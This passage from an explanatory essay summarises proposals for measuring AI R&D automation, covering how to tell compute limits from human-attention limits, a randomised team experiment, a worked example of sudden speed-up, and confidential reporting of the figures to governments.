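In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects on progress and human oversight. Three of them would help distinguish a shortage of compute from a shortage of human attention: how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its compute between activities, and what share of research spending goes to compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

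| Measure | If compute is the limit | If human steps are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | more planning and waiting for experiments | more reviewing and directing AI |
| Use of compute | agents and experiments compete for chips | chips or agents wait for people's decisions |
| Compute's share of spending | tends to rise | tends to level off as people become more valuable |
| Managers' estimates | doubling compute helps most | doubling researchers helps most |

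None of these measurements identifies research that companies haven't reorganized yet, because either input could be the limit under today's methods. If a lack of reorganization is the explanation, the measurements should change over time. Chan and colleagues' most relevant proposal is to track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that amount began to fall much faster while a company's chips and the quality of its AI systems stayed about the same, reorganization would be a likely cause.

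Chips and AI systems improve together, so an experiment would be more convincing. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, and using AI labor to reduce the experiment's cost. Letting some teams also redesign their methods would test the third explanation.

Even good measures of automation could miss a coming acceleration. Suppose AI does 90% of the steps in a process 100 times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole process is then about nine times as fast. If AI takes over the last 10% at the same speed, the process becomes 100 times as fast, though measured automation has risen only from 90% to 100%. Chan and colleagues warn that this kind of jump could happen and that many of their measures show automation only after it has occurred.

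Companies already have much of the data. For example, they can calculate compute's share of research spending with ordinary accounting, though tracking researchers' time would need new software and raises privacy concerns. The main obstacle to publishing is that figures on compute reveal a company's resources and priorities to competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reporting to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals published. They also want outside organizations to check the results, since a company that fears regulation could understate how much of its research it has automated.
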